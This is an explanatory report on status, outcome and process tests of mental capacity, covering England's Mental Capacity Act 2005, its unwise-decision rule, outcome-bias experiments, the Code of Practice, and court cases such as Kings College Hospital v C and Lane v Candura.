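# Process and Outcome Tests of Decision-Making Capacity

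## Capacity and the three ways of testing it

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Much of the American literature uses "competence" for the same thing. Adults normally choose for themselves whether to have an operation, where to live and how to spend their money, and other people may choose for them only when they lack capacity. The assessor is the person who judges capacity, often a doctor, sometimes a social worker and, if the matter goes to court, a judge.

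Assessors can test decision-making capacity in three ways. Under a status test, they look at the person's characteristics, such as age or diagnosis. Under an outcome test, they judge whether the person's choice is acceptable or reasonable. Under a process test, they look at how the person reaches the choice. Law and medicine in many countries have settled on the process test, which lawyers call the functional test.

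An imagined patient shows how the three tests differ. She is 80 and in the early stages of dementia. Her surgeon has found a tumour in her bowel and advises an operation, which she refuses. The operation would probably cure her, and without it she will probably die within two years.

A status test would find that she lacks capacity because she has dementia, is 80 or lives on a certain kind of ward, and the assessor need not even speak to her. She would have failed even if she had accepted the operation. *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1991), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a rule that no patient on a long-stay geriatric ward can make a will. It calls this "a gross and misleading oversimplification", but allows that a status test is convenient where the law needs a rough and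 uniform line, as with the voting age. Status tests also survive in psychiatry. *Mental capacity* (2017), a review article for psychiatrists, classes the Mental Health Act 1983 as a status test, because doctors who detain and treat people against their will under it rely on the presence of mental illness as a proxy.

In an outcome test, the assessor judges the patient's capacity by her decision. She has refused an operation that would probably cure her, which few people would do and the surgeon would not, so the assessor concludes that she lacks capacity. Had she agreed, she would have passed without anyone checking whether she knew what the operation was for.

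An assessor using a process test has to talk to the patient about her decision. Suppose a woman refuses surgery. She explains that she has a tumour, that surgery would probably remove it and that she will probably die without it, but that she nursed her husband through months of operations and would rather have a shorter time at home. She passes, even if the surgeon thinks she is making a sad mistake. If she instead insists that there is no tumour and that the scan belongs to the patient in the next bed, and careful explanation doesn't change her mind, she very likely fails. Her refusal is the same in both cases, and only an assessor using a process test would treat them differently.

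A patient who agrees to the recommended treatment can also lack capacity. *Mental capacity* gives the example of a 42-year-old woman with severe depression who consents to electroconvulsive therapy, the treatment her doctors think best for her. She consents because she has heard that it might kill her and believes that she deserves to die. An outcome test would find that she has capacity, because she agrees with her doctors. Her doctors conclude that they cannot rely on her consent, and they give the treatment under the Mental Health Act, which provides legal protections.

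### What follows from a finding of incapacity

If the woman with the tumour has capacity, her refusal ends the matter. If she lacks it, other people decide for her. In England and Wales they do so under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A surgeon who has taken reasonable steps to establish whether she lacks capacity, and who reasonably believes both that she does and that the operation is in her best interests, stands in the same legal position as if she had been able to consent and had done so. (The surgeon remains liable for negligence.)

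"Best interests" means more than the best medical result. The person deciding must consider the patient's past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and whether she is likely to regain capacity. They must also take account of the views of relatives and carers where it is practicable to consult them, and the patient should take as full a part as she can. The person deciding must weigh these factors but doesn't have to follow them. A surgeon who has done so can still lawfully operate on a woman who has said no, and staff can restrain her if the restraint is proportionate and they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her.

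The surgeon's general protection does not override a refusal of the treatment that she made in advance, while she had capacity. If she gave a relative or friend a lasting power of attorney, that person may have the authority to decide. The Court of Protection, which rules on capacity disputes in England and Wales, can also settle the matter itself or appoint a deputy to make decisions for her. Still, she loses the choice because she is found to lack capacity, so how an assessor reaches that finding matters a good deal.

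### The four abilities

Clinicians who use a process test usually look for four abilities. Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set them out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1988, and the Law Commission summarised their account three years later. A patient needs a certain standard in each:

- Understanding: taking in the relevant information, which the assessor can check by asking for a paraphrase.
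- Appreciation: recognising that the information applies to oneself, and that one has the illness in question.
- Reasoning: reaching a conclusion that is consistent with the premises one started from.
- Expressing a choice: stating a preference and holding to it long enough for others to act on it.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, one of the most widely used research instruments in the field, rests on the same four.

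### The Mental Capacity Act

The Mental Capacity Act received Royal Assent on 7 April 2005. Its first three sections contain the whole test and came fully into force in October 2007. Section 1 lists principles, of which the most relevant here are a presumption of capacity, a duty to help people decide, and a rule about unwise decisions.

A person "must be assumed to have capacity" until someone establishes the opposite. Anyone who doubts that the woman of 80 has capacity must therefore prove that she lacks it. In court proceedings the standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning that incapacity must be more likely than not. Under section 2, nobody can establish incapacity merely by pointing to her age or appearance, or to a condition that might lead people to make unjustified assumptions about her.

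Under section 1(3), anyone assessing a person may also conclude that they cannot decide only if "all practicable steps to help him to do so have been taken without success". The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) give the examples of making sure that the person is in comfortable surroundings and bringing in an expert to help them express their views. Under section 3, an assessor cannot treat a person as failing to understand if they can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances, such as one that uses simple language or pictures.

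Under the unwise-decision rule in section 1(4), nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". According to the Explanatory Notes, someone who has the necessary ability therefore has a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions", including ones that others would not think in that person's best interests. This clause rules out a pure outcome test. English courts have had to work out how far the word "merely" allows the choice to count alongside other evidence. The official note on *Section 1* of Northern Ireland's 2016 statute states more bluntly that whether a person is able to decide is "only to be determined by reference to the matters mentioned in section 4", which lists the abilities.

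Section 3 of the English Act contains the test proper, which has four parts. A person is unable to make a decision if unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the relevant information;
- retain it;
- "use or weigh that information as part of the process of making the decision";
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means.

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of choosing either way and of not choosing at all. A person who can retain this information only for a short period may still have capacity. The Explanatory Notes describe inability to communicate as a residual category, mainly for a few people with locked-in syndrome who can think but cannot signal at all. A patient with the syndrome who can blink for yes and no is not in this category.

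The Act's test matches the four abilities closely but not exactly. It has a separate part for retention but not for appreciation or reasoning. Most of what those two words cover falls under the third part, using or weighing the information, which this report calls weighing. This was deliberate, at least for appreciation. *Mental capacity* records that the Law Commission chose the phrase "using or weighing" to "deflect" the issue.

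Failing one of the four parts is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity. Under section 2, the inability must also come from "an impairment of, or a disturbance in the functioning of, the mind or brain", whether permanent or temporary. The Explanatory Notes call this the "diagnostic test". A person who cannot reach a decision but has no such impairment, perhaps because a domineering son has frightened her, does not lack capacity under the Act, and anyone who wants to protect her must use other law. *Mental capacity* describes the requirement as a status test kept as a threshold within a process test, which seems right. Unlike in a pure status test, the impairment alone does not establish incapacity. The woman with the tumour meets the threshold because she has dementia, but she lacks capacity only if the dementia also leaves her unable to do one of the four things.

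A finding about capacity applies only to the decision being assessed. A person might be unable to manage her investments but able to refuse surgery, and an assessment made on a bad afternoon may not hold the next morning.

### How the process test won

The Act followed nearly thirty years of argument, which was mostly American in the early years. In 1977 Roth, Meisel and Lidz published a paper in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* that set out five competing tests of competence to consent to treatment. The least demanding was evidencing a choice, which a patient passed by showing any preference at all. The others depended on whether the choice had a "reasonable" outcome, whether it rested on "rational" reasons, whether the patient was able to understand the information, and whether the patient had actually understood it.

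The outcome test was thus listed as a test in actual use, and the three did not choose one test as the best. They likened the search for a single test to a search for the Holy Grail, and suggested that different tests might suit different settings, depending on the risks and benefits at stake. They also doubted that the wording of a test would settle much, because judgments of competence "reflect social considerations and societal biases" as well as law and medicine. *Mental capacity* points out that no clinician recommends a treatment without thinking it appropriate, so an outcome test of whether the patient's choice is rational measures the clinician's idea of rationality as much as the patient's.

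Five years later, in 1982, the US President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine and Biomedical and Behavioral Research reported on informed consent in *Making Health Care Decisions*. By the Law Commission's account, it distinguished outcome, status and function approaches, backed function, and held that a standard which looks solely at the content of a decision is inadequate. The President's Commission still said that a patient's membership of a group whose members often cannot decide, or a highly idiosyncratic choice, should put professionals on the alert, "but it does not conclusively resolve the matter".

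The reason is that the President's Commission took capacity to consist of the ability to communicate and understand, the ability to reason about one's options, and a set of values and goals against which to compare them. If the patient's own goals are the standard, a choice that looks foolish by the doctor's goals is weak evidence of incapacity. The Commission also thought that judging capacity takes no special medical skill, and that the finding "rests on a judgment of the type that an informed lay person might make".

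According to the Law Commission's project page, *Mental Incapacity*, the case Re F drew public attention in 1989 to the fact that nobody in England, not even a court, had a procedure for making a medical decision on behalf of an adult who could not make it. The Commission began work on the subject that year. One of the Commissioners was Brenda Hoggett, later Lady Hale, whom a legal textbook from the Legal Action Group describes as an important driver of the reform.

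The Commission's 1991 paper found that English judges already used something close to a process test. The Commissioners wrote that capacity at common law depends on "understanding rather than wisdom". But judges and Parliament had adapted the basic test piecemeal, so that the Mental Health Act 1983 alone contained three different approaches. The Commissioners also suspected that, whatever the law was in theory, people often applied outcome and status tests in everyday practice.

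The Commissioners objected that both the outcome and status tests "take insufficient account of personal values and perspectives" and tend to undermine respect for individual rights. This is a strong argument against the outcome test. If a decision is incompetent because it conflicts with the assessor's views, a person with unusual values can pass only by conforming. The objection to the status test is that the assessor never assesses the individual at all. However, the Commissioners thought that basic understanding might not be enough for some purposes, and that it might be necessary to question the quality of a person's insight and thinking.

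Most respondents to the Commission favoured the process test, but complained that the existing versions were unclear and not widely understood. The Commission was at first inclined to omit a rule on unwise decisions. New Zealand had enacted one in 1988, but the Commissioners doubted that England needed it, since a definition based on the process of deciding would already steer assessors away from the outcome.

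The final report followed in 1995, with a draft Bill attached. According to *Mental capacity*, the Commission rejected the status test in this report as unfair and stigmatising and chose the process test. It also explained why people must be able to weigh information as well as understand it. Some people understand the facts but cannot act on them, because of a compulsion or because someone else's will has overpowered their own, and the Commission did not consider them to have capacity for decisions made in that condition.

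The Joint Ethico-Medical Committee was not persuaded. In its comments on the draft Bill, it maintained that in practice the best way to test comprehension is "to observe a rational decision as outcome", meaning a decision that a person of ordinary prudence might make. This test is attractive because a choice, unlike comprehension, can be observed directly. But the depressed woman who wanted the treatment to kill her would pass it, and the woman of 80 who could explain exactly why she preferred to go home would fail.

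Ministers were slow to act on the report. John M. Taylor, a junior minister in the Lord Chancellor's Department, welcomed it in a written answer of November 1995 in Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, but said it raised "important and sensitive issues of principle". An interdepartmental working group had given ministers an initial report by 1 September, and the next step was up to them. Scotland legislated first, in 2000. When a Bill for England and Wales reached Parliament, a joint committee of both Houses pressed for the guiding principles to appear in the statute itself. The government agreed, which is why the unwise-decision rule is in section 1.

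## A doubtful choice as prompt, as evidence and as the test itself

To apply the unwise-decision rule, an assessor has to know what counts as judging someone by the outcome, and how the word "merely" still allows an unwise choice to be used. Both points cause confusion, because "outcome" has several meanings and an assessor can use a choice in several ways without treating it as proof of incapacity.

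### Three meanings of "outcome"

"Outcome" can mean the content of a choice, its expected consequences or its result. When the woman of 80 with a bowel tumour refuses the operation, the content of her choice is the refusal. The expected consequences are what a well-informed person would predict that day, that she will probably die within two years without surgery, which would probably cure her. The result is what then happens. She may die in the spring, or live four more years and die of something else.

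An outcome test of capacity is based on the content of the decision. A surgeon who finds a patient's refusal unacceptable is usually thinking of its expected consequences, though people also object to choices that will harm nobody, such as a legacy to an unpopular sect. Expected consequences also belong in a process test, because they are part of the relevant information. The assessor has to know them to find out whether the patient understands them, but doesn't have to decide whether they are worth accepting.

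A sound choice can have a bad result. Suppose that a man of 55 has a heart condition and such bad chest pain that he has stopped working. Without an operation he can expect to live to 65, in pain. A bypass would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the life expectancy of 70 applies only to those who survive surgery, the operation gives him a 92% chance of 15 more years, or 13.8 years on average, against 10 years without it. On this measure the operation would be worth having even if it killed almost one patient in three. Yet of every 100 men who choose it, 8 will die in surgery and lose the ten years they could have expected without it, even though their choice was as sound as that of the other 92.

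The average doesn't settle the choice, either. A man with a nine-year-old son might refuse because he can't face even an 8% chance of dying this year and leaving the boy. He understands the same figures but gives more weight to the near future, so he would pass a process test too.

### Judging a decision by its result

The heart patient comes from an experiment in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which tested whether people rate a decision as worse because it happened to turn out badly. Baron and Hershey called this tendency outcome bias. Someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, as when the government sets up an inquiry after a space shuttle crash. To rule this out, they gave participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probabilities, and varied only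 the result.

In the first experiment, 20 students each rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). When a physician chose the bypass, the mean rating was 0.85 if the patient survived and −0.05 if the patient died. Across all the matched pairs, the average gap was 0.70. When the patient had made the decision, the gap was smaller, at 0.48, but still significant. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but they showed the bias too.

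Four more experiments showed the same pattern. In one, 29 students also predicted the physician's future competence as a medical decision-maker (not legal capacity) on a scale from 0 to 100. Their predictions were about 3.4 points higher on average after a good result, even though Baron and Hershey had excluded anyone who thought results should affect the prediction.

Another experiment bears more directly on who should be allowed to decide. The researchers asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing gambles for both of them, and then asked whether they would let the classmate go on choosing. Among those told the gambles had won, 18 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Among those told the gambles had lost, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

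The samples were small, but a much larger replication supports the main finding. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered their study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and gave the bypass case to 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. When the patient had decided, the mean rating was 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure, a gap of 0.77 standard deviations. When the physician had decided, the gap was 1.10 standard deviations. Aiyer and colleagues give the original gaps for the same case as 0.21 and 0.53, but the change of design makes the figures hard to compare.

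The replication is harder to interpret than the original study because most of its participants thought that results should count. Many of them were therefore applying a standard they accepted, however mistaken, rather than departing from one. Only 44 said that results should not count. Their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations between success and failure, but with so few people the true difference could be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Aiyer and colleagues also used a single scenario and had no version without a result, so they could not tell whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

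These experiments bear on capacity less directly than they may seem to. They concern results, and in most disputes over capacity there is no result yet. The surgeon objects to what the woman of 80 has chosen and to what he expects will follow. Outcome bias is a danger mainly for people who look back, such as a reviewer who asks after a death whether the ward should have accepted a refusal. Lewis and Simmons (2020) suggest that a related bias operates before the event. They found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high, but this is a finding about people's own motivation, not about how they judge someone else's choice. What does carry over is that people can reject a standard and go on applying it, so an assessor who sincerely accepts the unwise-decision rule may still break it. (A later section asks whether AI systems show outcome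 bias.)

### What "merely" permits

An assessor can use a doubtful choice in three ways. It can be a prompt to ask whether the person has capacity. It can be evidence, which the assessor considers with everything else that bears on how the person reached the choice. Or it can be the test itself, so that the choice alone determines whether the person has capacity.

The unwise-decision rule allows a doubtful choice to prompt an inquiry into capacity. A doctor who wonders whether a patient can decide, and talks to her to find out, has not yet treated her as unable to decide. The presumption of capacity still applies while they talk.

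The word "merely" matters most when the choice is used as evidence. It rules out a finding of incapacity based only on the unwisdom of the choice, but allows one based on the choice together with other signs that the person cannot understand or weigh the information. Lawyers' summaries sometimes drop the word. Serjeants' Inn's *Court of Protection Guide Version 3.3* (2024), for example, states that a person is "not treated as lacking capacity because they make an unwise decision". An assessor who took this wording strictly might leave a string of ruinous choices out of the assessment, which the Act does not require.

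Suppose that surgeons offer the same operation to 100 patients with early dementia, 10 of whom cannot weigh the information. Five of those 10 refuse, as do 9 of the 90 who can weigh it. Of the 14 patients who refuse, 5 lack capacity, or about 36%, compared with 10% of the whole group. A refusal is therefore evidence of incapacity and a good reason to look more closely, but most of the patients who refuse in this example have capacity.

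Now suppose the operation is so plainly beneficial that only 1 of the 90 capable patients refuses it. Five of the 6 refusers, or 83%, then lack capacity. That is well above the balance of probabilities, so on the arithmetic alone an assessor could find that all six lack capacity without speaking to any of them. The unwise-decision rule forbids this, so it is stricter than a rule against jumping to conclusions. There are good reasons for this strictness. In real life nobody has the figures, and an assessor who estimates how few capable people would refuse is really estimating what sensible people want, which is the point in dispute. The sixth patient would also lose her choice because of what other patients are like, which was the objection to the status test.

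The same figures show the weakness of using only refusals as prompts. The other 5 patients who cannot weigh the information have agreed to the operation, so staff who assess only those who refuse will miss them. Those staff will in effect have used an outcome test to decide who gets a process test. The depressed woman who consented to electroconvulsive therapy in the hope that it would kill her is this kind of patient. A later section gives figures on how often refusals prompt assessments.

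A choice loses value as evidence once the assessor knows how the person made it. Baron and Hershey made a similar point about results, which are most useful to a judge who knows little about what the decision-maker knew. Before the conversation, the woman's refusal of surgery is nearly all the evidence the assessor has. Once the assessor knows that she understands the prognosis and that she watched her husband go through months of operations, the oddness of the refusal adds very little evidence.

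The exception is a person whose conduct doesn't match what they say. A man with a brain injury may explain clearly why he should not spend his rent money, then spend it the same afternoon, week after week. His conduct is then better evidence than his explanation of whether he can use the information.

Coggon and Kong, in *From Best Interests to Better Interests*, examine the case law and the parliamentary debates and argue that the Act's unwise-decision rule is irreconcilable with its principle that others must decide in a person's best interests when that person lacks capacity. In theory an assessor can obey both, because they apply to different people. This is difficult in practice because the same professional often applies them one after the other. A surgeon who already believes that an operation is best for the patient has to set that belief aside while judging her capacity, then return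 to it if she is found to lack capacity.

### The Code of Practice

The official guidance is the UK government's *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2007). According to the government's web page for the Code, the Act requires professionals, paid carers and people who hold a lasting power of attorney, among others, to have regard to the Code.

The government has never updated the 2007 Code and did not take forward a replacement on which it consulted in 2022, according to *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, a post on the specialist legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy. In October 2025 the UK government announced another consultation to inform a final revised Code, which would be laid in Parliament. The highlights in the website's *December 2026 39 Essex Chambers Mental Capacity Report now out* (2026) do not include a revised Code, so the 2007 text still seems to be in force.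 Professionals can and should depart from it where courts have since made clear that the Act means something else. 39 Essex Chambers (2025), a set of barristers, has prepared an unofficial guide to the most obviously outdated parts.

The Code's guidance on unwise decisions starts from the fact that people have their own values, beliefs and preferences. In one of its examples, Mr Garvey, a man of 40 with a history of mental health problems, decides to spend £2,000 of his savings on a camper van and travel around Scotland for six months. His community psychiatric nurse worries that his health will deteriorate without continuous support, which is a legitimate reason to question his capacity. Their conversation shows that he has capacity, because he knows about the risk and wants the break anyway.

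Under paragraph 2.11 of the Code, there may be "cause for concern" if a person's unwise choices keep exposing them to serious danger, including from people who might exploit them, or if a single choice is "obviously irrational or out of character". Neither necessarily means that the person lacks capacity, but "further investigation" may be needed, taking account of their past choices. The investigator might ask whether the person has developed a condition that affects their capacity, whether they give in easily to undue pressure, and whether they need more information. Only the first question is directly about incapacity. If the person lacks information, the remedy is to supply it, and if they are under pressure, they may need protection by other means.

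An assessor decides whether a choice is out of character by comparing it with the person's own earlier choices, but has only a personal sense of what is rational to decide whether it is "obviously irrational". Reliance on that personal sense is what made the outcome test objectionable. It is tolerable in a prompt, where the worst result is a conversation the person did not need, but would not be tolerable in a finding about capacity.

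The Code also allows past choices to count as evidence, within limits. Its examples of doubtful patterns involve people with a continuing condition, whose decisions may each make sense alone but cause concern when considered together. Paragraph 4.30 separates unwise decisions, which a person has the right to make, from decisions that come from a failure to understand the risks or an inability to weigh the information. Earlier decisions of the second kind can form part of an assessment, particularly if the person keeps making decisions that lead to harm. A record of bad decisions is therefore not enough. If a woman has let three builders overcharge her, the assessor needs to know whether she realised what she was paying, because she may have knowingly overpaid to avoid haggling.

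Clinical guidance puts more emphasis on support. NICE, which issues guidance for health and social care in England, repeats the unwise-decision rule in its recommendations on helping people to decide, and notes that the person being supported may at times want to do something that "appears unwise". A helper who thinks a choice is unwise should therefore go on helping. NICE also advises staff to watch for coercion by whoever the person has chosen to support them, and to consult a safeguarding lead if they suspect it.

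### A Jehovah's Witness refuses blood

A woman of 60 needs major surgery and refuses any blood transfusion. She is a lifelong Jehovah's Witness, a member of a Christian denomination that forbids transfusion. Her doctors tell her that she may bleed to death.

Her refusal is almost worthless as evidence of incapacity, because members of her faith who can weigh the information make the same choice. The refusal is also consistent with her past choices. A sudden request for blood would depart from them, although she would be entitled to change her mind. The Code mentions Jehovah's Witnesses only in its advice on communication, as people whose beliefs may influence how they approach information about treatment.

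Her doctors should still talk to her because, under the Code, it is especially important that a person understands the information when the consequences could be grave. They would find out whether she knows that she could die and knows what they can do for her without blood. If a fever has left her confused about where she is, or she thinks the transfusion would be poison, that confusion is the reason to doubt her capacity, not her religion. If a relative at the bedside answers every question for her, they should see her alone. The case is easy because her faith is lifelong. If she had left it thirty years ago and returned to it overnight while feverish, the same refusal would be a good reason to assess her capacity. A later section discusses the harder question of whether someone who treats one consideration as decisive is weighing the information at all.

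### A gift of all one's savings

A 78-year-old widower who has always been careful with money transfers his entire savings of £60,000 to someone else. The gift is out of character and hard to reverse, and he may have been swindled. Even though nobody's life is at risk, the gift is a much stronger prompt to assess capacity than the Witness's refusal.

The gift alone doesn't show whether anything went wrong, or what. He may have given the money to his granddaughter for a house, knowing that his pension covers his bills and that he has a year to live. He may have given it to a fraudster who would have fooled most people, in which case he does not lack capacity under the Act, because no impairment of his mind caused the decision. He may have given it to a neighbour who threatened him. Or dementia may have left him unable to retain the fact that £60,000 was all he had. To tell these apart, an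 assessor has to ask him how much he gave, what he has left to live on, who the recipient is and why he gave it.

The Code includes a milder example of the same kind, but treats it less carefully than its own principles require. Cyril, an elderly man with early signs of dementia who used to be thrifty, spends nearly £300 on fresh fish from a door-to-door salesman. This alone may not mean that he lacks capacity to manage his affairs. But his daughter discovers that he has also overpaid his cleaner several times and made payments from his savings that he cannot account for, so she uses her lasting power of attorney to take control of his chequebook. Only the unexplained payments bear directly on how he makes decisions. The example includes no conversation about whether he knew the price of the fish or meant to be generous to his cleaner, and an assessor who followed it would come close to inferring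 incapacity from a series of unwise choices.

### A refusal without reasons

A man of 50 has a badly infected foot. His doctors advise surgery and warn him that the infection could kill him. He says "No", and when they ask why, he tells them it is none of their business.

This case is the hardest for a process test because he has given the assessor no reasons to examine. He would fail by default under the test of "rational" reasons that Roth, Meisel and Lidz described in 1977. The Mental Capacity Act requires him to be able to communicate his decision, which he has done, but doesn't require him to give reasons. Anyone who doubts his capacity must prove that he lacks it, so a doctor who found incapacity from the refusal alone would be treating him as unable to decide merely because his choice is unwise.

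Staff may be able to remove the cause of his silence, and their duty to help people decide obliges them to try. In an example from the Code, a surgeon on the early morning ward round asks Luke, a young man with a brain injury, to consent to an operation on his leg. Luke gets angry and says he doesn't want to talk about it. His nurse knows that he is more alert later in the day and responds better to one person than to a group, so she takes him to a private room after lunch and explains the operation again. He understands it and has capacity to decide.

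If the man with the infected foot still won't explain himself, the assessor can look for other evidence of how he thinks. He may ask sensible questions about the antibiotics, or have told his sister that he would rather die than lose a leg. But he may instead be drowsy, think he is in a hotel, or deny that anything is wrong with his foot. Signs like these would count against his capacity even if he had agreed to the surgery, so they are evidence about the process. If there are none, the presumption of capacity stands and the doctors must accept his refusal. Some people who cannot weigh the information will pass because they keep quiet. The alternative is to make every patient who refuses treatment justify the refusal to the satisfaction of the person whose advice they rejected.

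## How courts have applied the unwise-decision rule

The unwise-decision rule matters most when a choice will probably kill the person who makes it. In November 2015 King's College Hospital in London asked the Court of Protection to let its doctors give dialysis to a woman who had refused it. In a detailed judgment, *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, Mr Justice MacDonald (2015) disagreed with two psychiatrists, found that she had capacity, and dismissed the application.

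### A refusal of dialysis

The patient, whom the court called C, was about 50. Within a year she had been treated for breast cancer and had lost a long relationship, her business and her home. In September 2015 she tried to kill herself with an overdose of paracetamol, which damaged her liver and kidneys. She then needed four hours of dialysis three times a week. Nine weeks later her liver was recovering but her kidneys were not. One consultant put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95%, but thought it would fall below 20% if they had not recovered within three months. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days.

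C had accepted dialysis for some weeks, with several refusals, but by November she was firmly refusing it. She said that it was painful and exhausting, that she feared depending on it for life, and that she still wanted to die. Her daughters told the court that she had always cared most about looks, money and what she called a "sparkly" life, and that she did not want to be old or poor. They did not want to lose her but believed the decision was hers to make.

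The hospital trust accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate her decision, so it argued only that she could not weigh the information. Dr R, a psychiatrist at the hospital who had assessed her several times, acknowledged that weighing is the hardest part of the test to assess because it involves the most subjective judgment. He thought that C could not weigh her good prognosis because she did not believe it, and that she had closed her mind to any future in which she recovered. Professor P, who gave a second opinion after an hour with C and an hour with her daughters, agreed. He added that she could not see things from her daughters' point of view, and described her response to her slow recovery as "petulant".

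Professor P diagnosed the patient with histrionic personality disorder, a lasting pattern of dramatic and attention-seeking behaviour. Dr R was reluctant to diagnose any personality disorder while she was so ill. Both were cautious about saying whether her refusal came from a disorder or plain stubbornness.

A third psychiatrist, Dr Stevens, whom the trust and the family had jointly instructed, concluded that C had capacity. He gave no reasons for his conclusion and no clear account of what he had asked her, and he failed to mention that she had taken an opiate painkiller about two hours before the one remark he quoted directly. MacDonald therefore could not simply adopt Dr Stevens's opinion, but he did accept his record of what C had said, which nobody disputed.

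### How the judge reached his conclusion

The trust had to prove that C lacked capacity, so C would win if the evidence was evenly balanced. MacDonald asked first whether she was unable to decide. He did not find that she was, so he did not need to ask whether an impairment had caused any inability.

Most importantly, he held that a person must be able to use the relevant information and determine how much weight to give it relative to everything else, but that the weight is up to them and they may give it none. So when a good prognosis has no effect on a patient's choice, the assessor has to find out whether she was unable to weigh it or had weighed it and decided to disregard it.

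The evidence about C was mixed. On 10 November she told Dr R there was only "a tiny sliver of hope" that she would get better. The same day she told Dr Stevens, "I know that I could get better", and said that she did not want it. One of her daughters explained that C responded to professionals according to whether she thought they were on her side, and that C did not think Dr R was.

C also had some reason to be pessimistic. Both psychiatrists who doubted her capacity had assumed that her doctors were consistently optimistic, but the medical notes showed otherwise. On 19 October a doctor told her only that it was possible she would get better. On 2 November another told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. Others were much more encouraging, and one professor said the next day that she could be out with a drink in her hand by Christmas. Given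 these mixed prognoses, MacDonald held that her fear of lifelong dialysis was not irrational.

Her other daughter, V, gave the strongest evidence. She said C had repeatedly told the family that she did not care whether her kidneys improved, and that she would still end her life if they did and the hospital discharged her. If C would have refused dialysis even with a certain recovery, her doubts about the prognosis cannot explain the refusal. Her thinking could still have been impaired in some other way, such as by severe depression, but the trust argued that she had a personality disorder and could not weigh the prognosis.

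MacDonald concluded that C had weighed many factors, including pain, exhaustion, the risk of long-term disability and the life she expected to return to. He worried that Dr R had set the test too high by looking for "a balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position", which many patients whose capacity nobody questions would not reach. Even if C had been unable to weigh the information, MacDonald would have had difficulty finding that a personality disorder was the cause, because the evidence might equally have described a strong-willed person with unusual views.

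He accepted that her decision could be called unwise and would "alarm and possibly horrify many", but held that this was not evidence of incapacity. He also emphasised that her doctors could keep trying to persuade her. He announced the result on the evening of the hearing and gave his reasons on 30 November. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), a commentary by barristers, it later emerged that C had died between the two dates.

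The barristers admired the judgment but disputed one point of law. The Act refers to a person who is unable "to use or weigh" information. MacDonald read this to mean the trust had to show that C could do neither. The barristers thought that being unable to do one of the two was enough. The difference matters for someone who can weigh the information but cannot use it, perhaps because of a compulsion. The Law Commission wanted the test to cover such a person, which favours the barristers' reading. The barristers did not think their reading would have changed the result for C. The judgment became a standard summary of the law, though a writer on Mental Capacity Law and Policy now calls it "then-authoritative" in *assessment of capacity*.

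### Two patients who refused amputation

The Massachusetts Appeals Court dealt with a similar dispute in *Lane v. Candura* (1978), long before England had a statute. Rosaria Candura, a 77-year-old widow, had gangrene in her right foot and lower leg. Surgeons had removed a toe and later part of the foot. She agreed to have the leg amputated, changed her mind on the morning of the operation, agreed again when a doctor she had known for years persuaded her, and then refused again. Her daughter asked a court to appoint her temporary guardian so that she could consent for her mother.

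The first judge granted the request. He called Candura's behaviour irrational, said that she had closed her mind to the whole issue, and was not satisfied that she had reached her decision by a rational process after considering the alternatives. The appeal judges unanimously reversed his order. A person is presumed competent until someone proves otherwise, so his doubts about how she had reached the decision did not amount to a finding that she was incompetent.

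One psychiatrist had testified that she could not make a rational choice, but the appeal judges thought he meant a medically rational one. He had inferred from her unwillingness to discuss the operation with him that she could not face the problem, and he regarded any refusal of life-saving treatment as suicidal. The judges also noted that nobody had questioned her competence until she withdrew her consent.

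Candura was confused about some things, her train of thought wandered, and her sense of time was distorted. But nobody had shown that this confusion affected her ability to understand that refusing the operation in effect meant choosing to die. She had said that she had been unhappy since her husband's death, did not want to burden her children or live in a nursing home, and doubted that the operation would cure her. The Massachusetts Appeals Court contrasted her with a Tennessee patient who wanted both to live and to keep her gangrenous feet, and did not appreciate that she had to choose. A court can identify that kind of failure without deciding which option is better. The Appeals Court also declined to treat Candura's changes of mind as a sign of incompetence, since her earlier operations and the prospect of never walking again made them easy to understand.

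*Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014), an English case heard by Mr Justice Peter Jackson, had much the same facts. JB was 62 and had paranoid schizophrenia, diabetes and a gangrenous right foot. She refused an amputation in October 2013, and by the end of January the dead foot had come off by itself. Surgeons then advised removing part of the leg to close the wound and prevent infection.

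JB's doctors could not agree on her capacity. One clinical psychologist assessed her twice in one day and reached opposite conclusions. The proposed operation also kept changing. On 4 February JB signed a consent form for an amputation above the knee. Two days later the hospital trust asked the court to approve one through the knee, and at the hearing it asked for one below the knee instead. JB's community psychiatrist testified that her rejection of the through-knee operation was evidence of incapacity, although the surgeons had also rejected it by then. The psychiatrist's evidence illustrates a problem with judging capacity by whether patients follow medical advice, since the advice may change.

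Jackson criticised the doctors for reversing the burden of proof, which required the trust to prove that JB could not decide. One had written that "one needs to be certain of her capacity", and another that she was "unable to clearly show" that she had considered the option. One surgeon had welcomed her signature on the consent form as a "window of opportunity". Jackson saw a danger that doctors would regard her as able to decide only when she agreed with them, and he warned against letting concern for a patient's welfare determine the assessment of her capacity.

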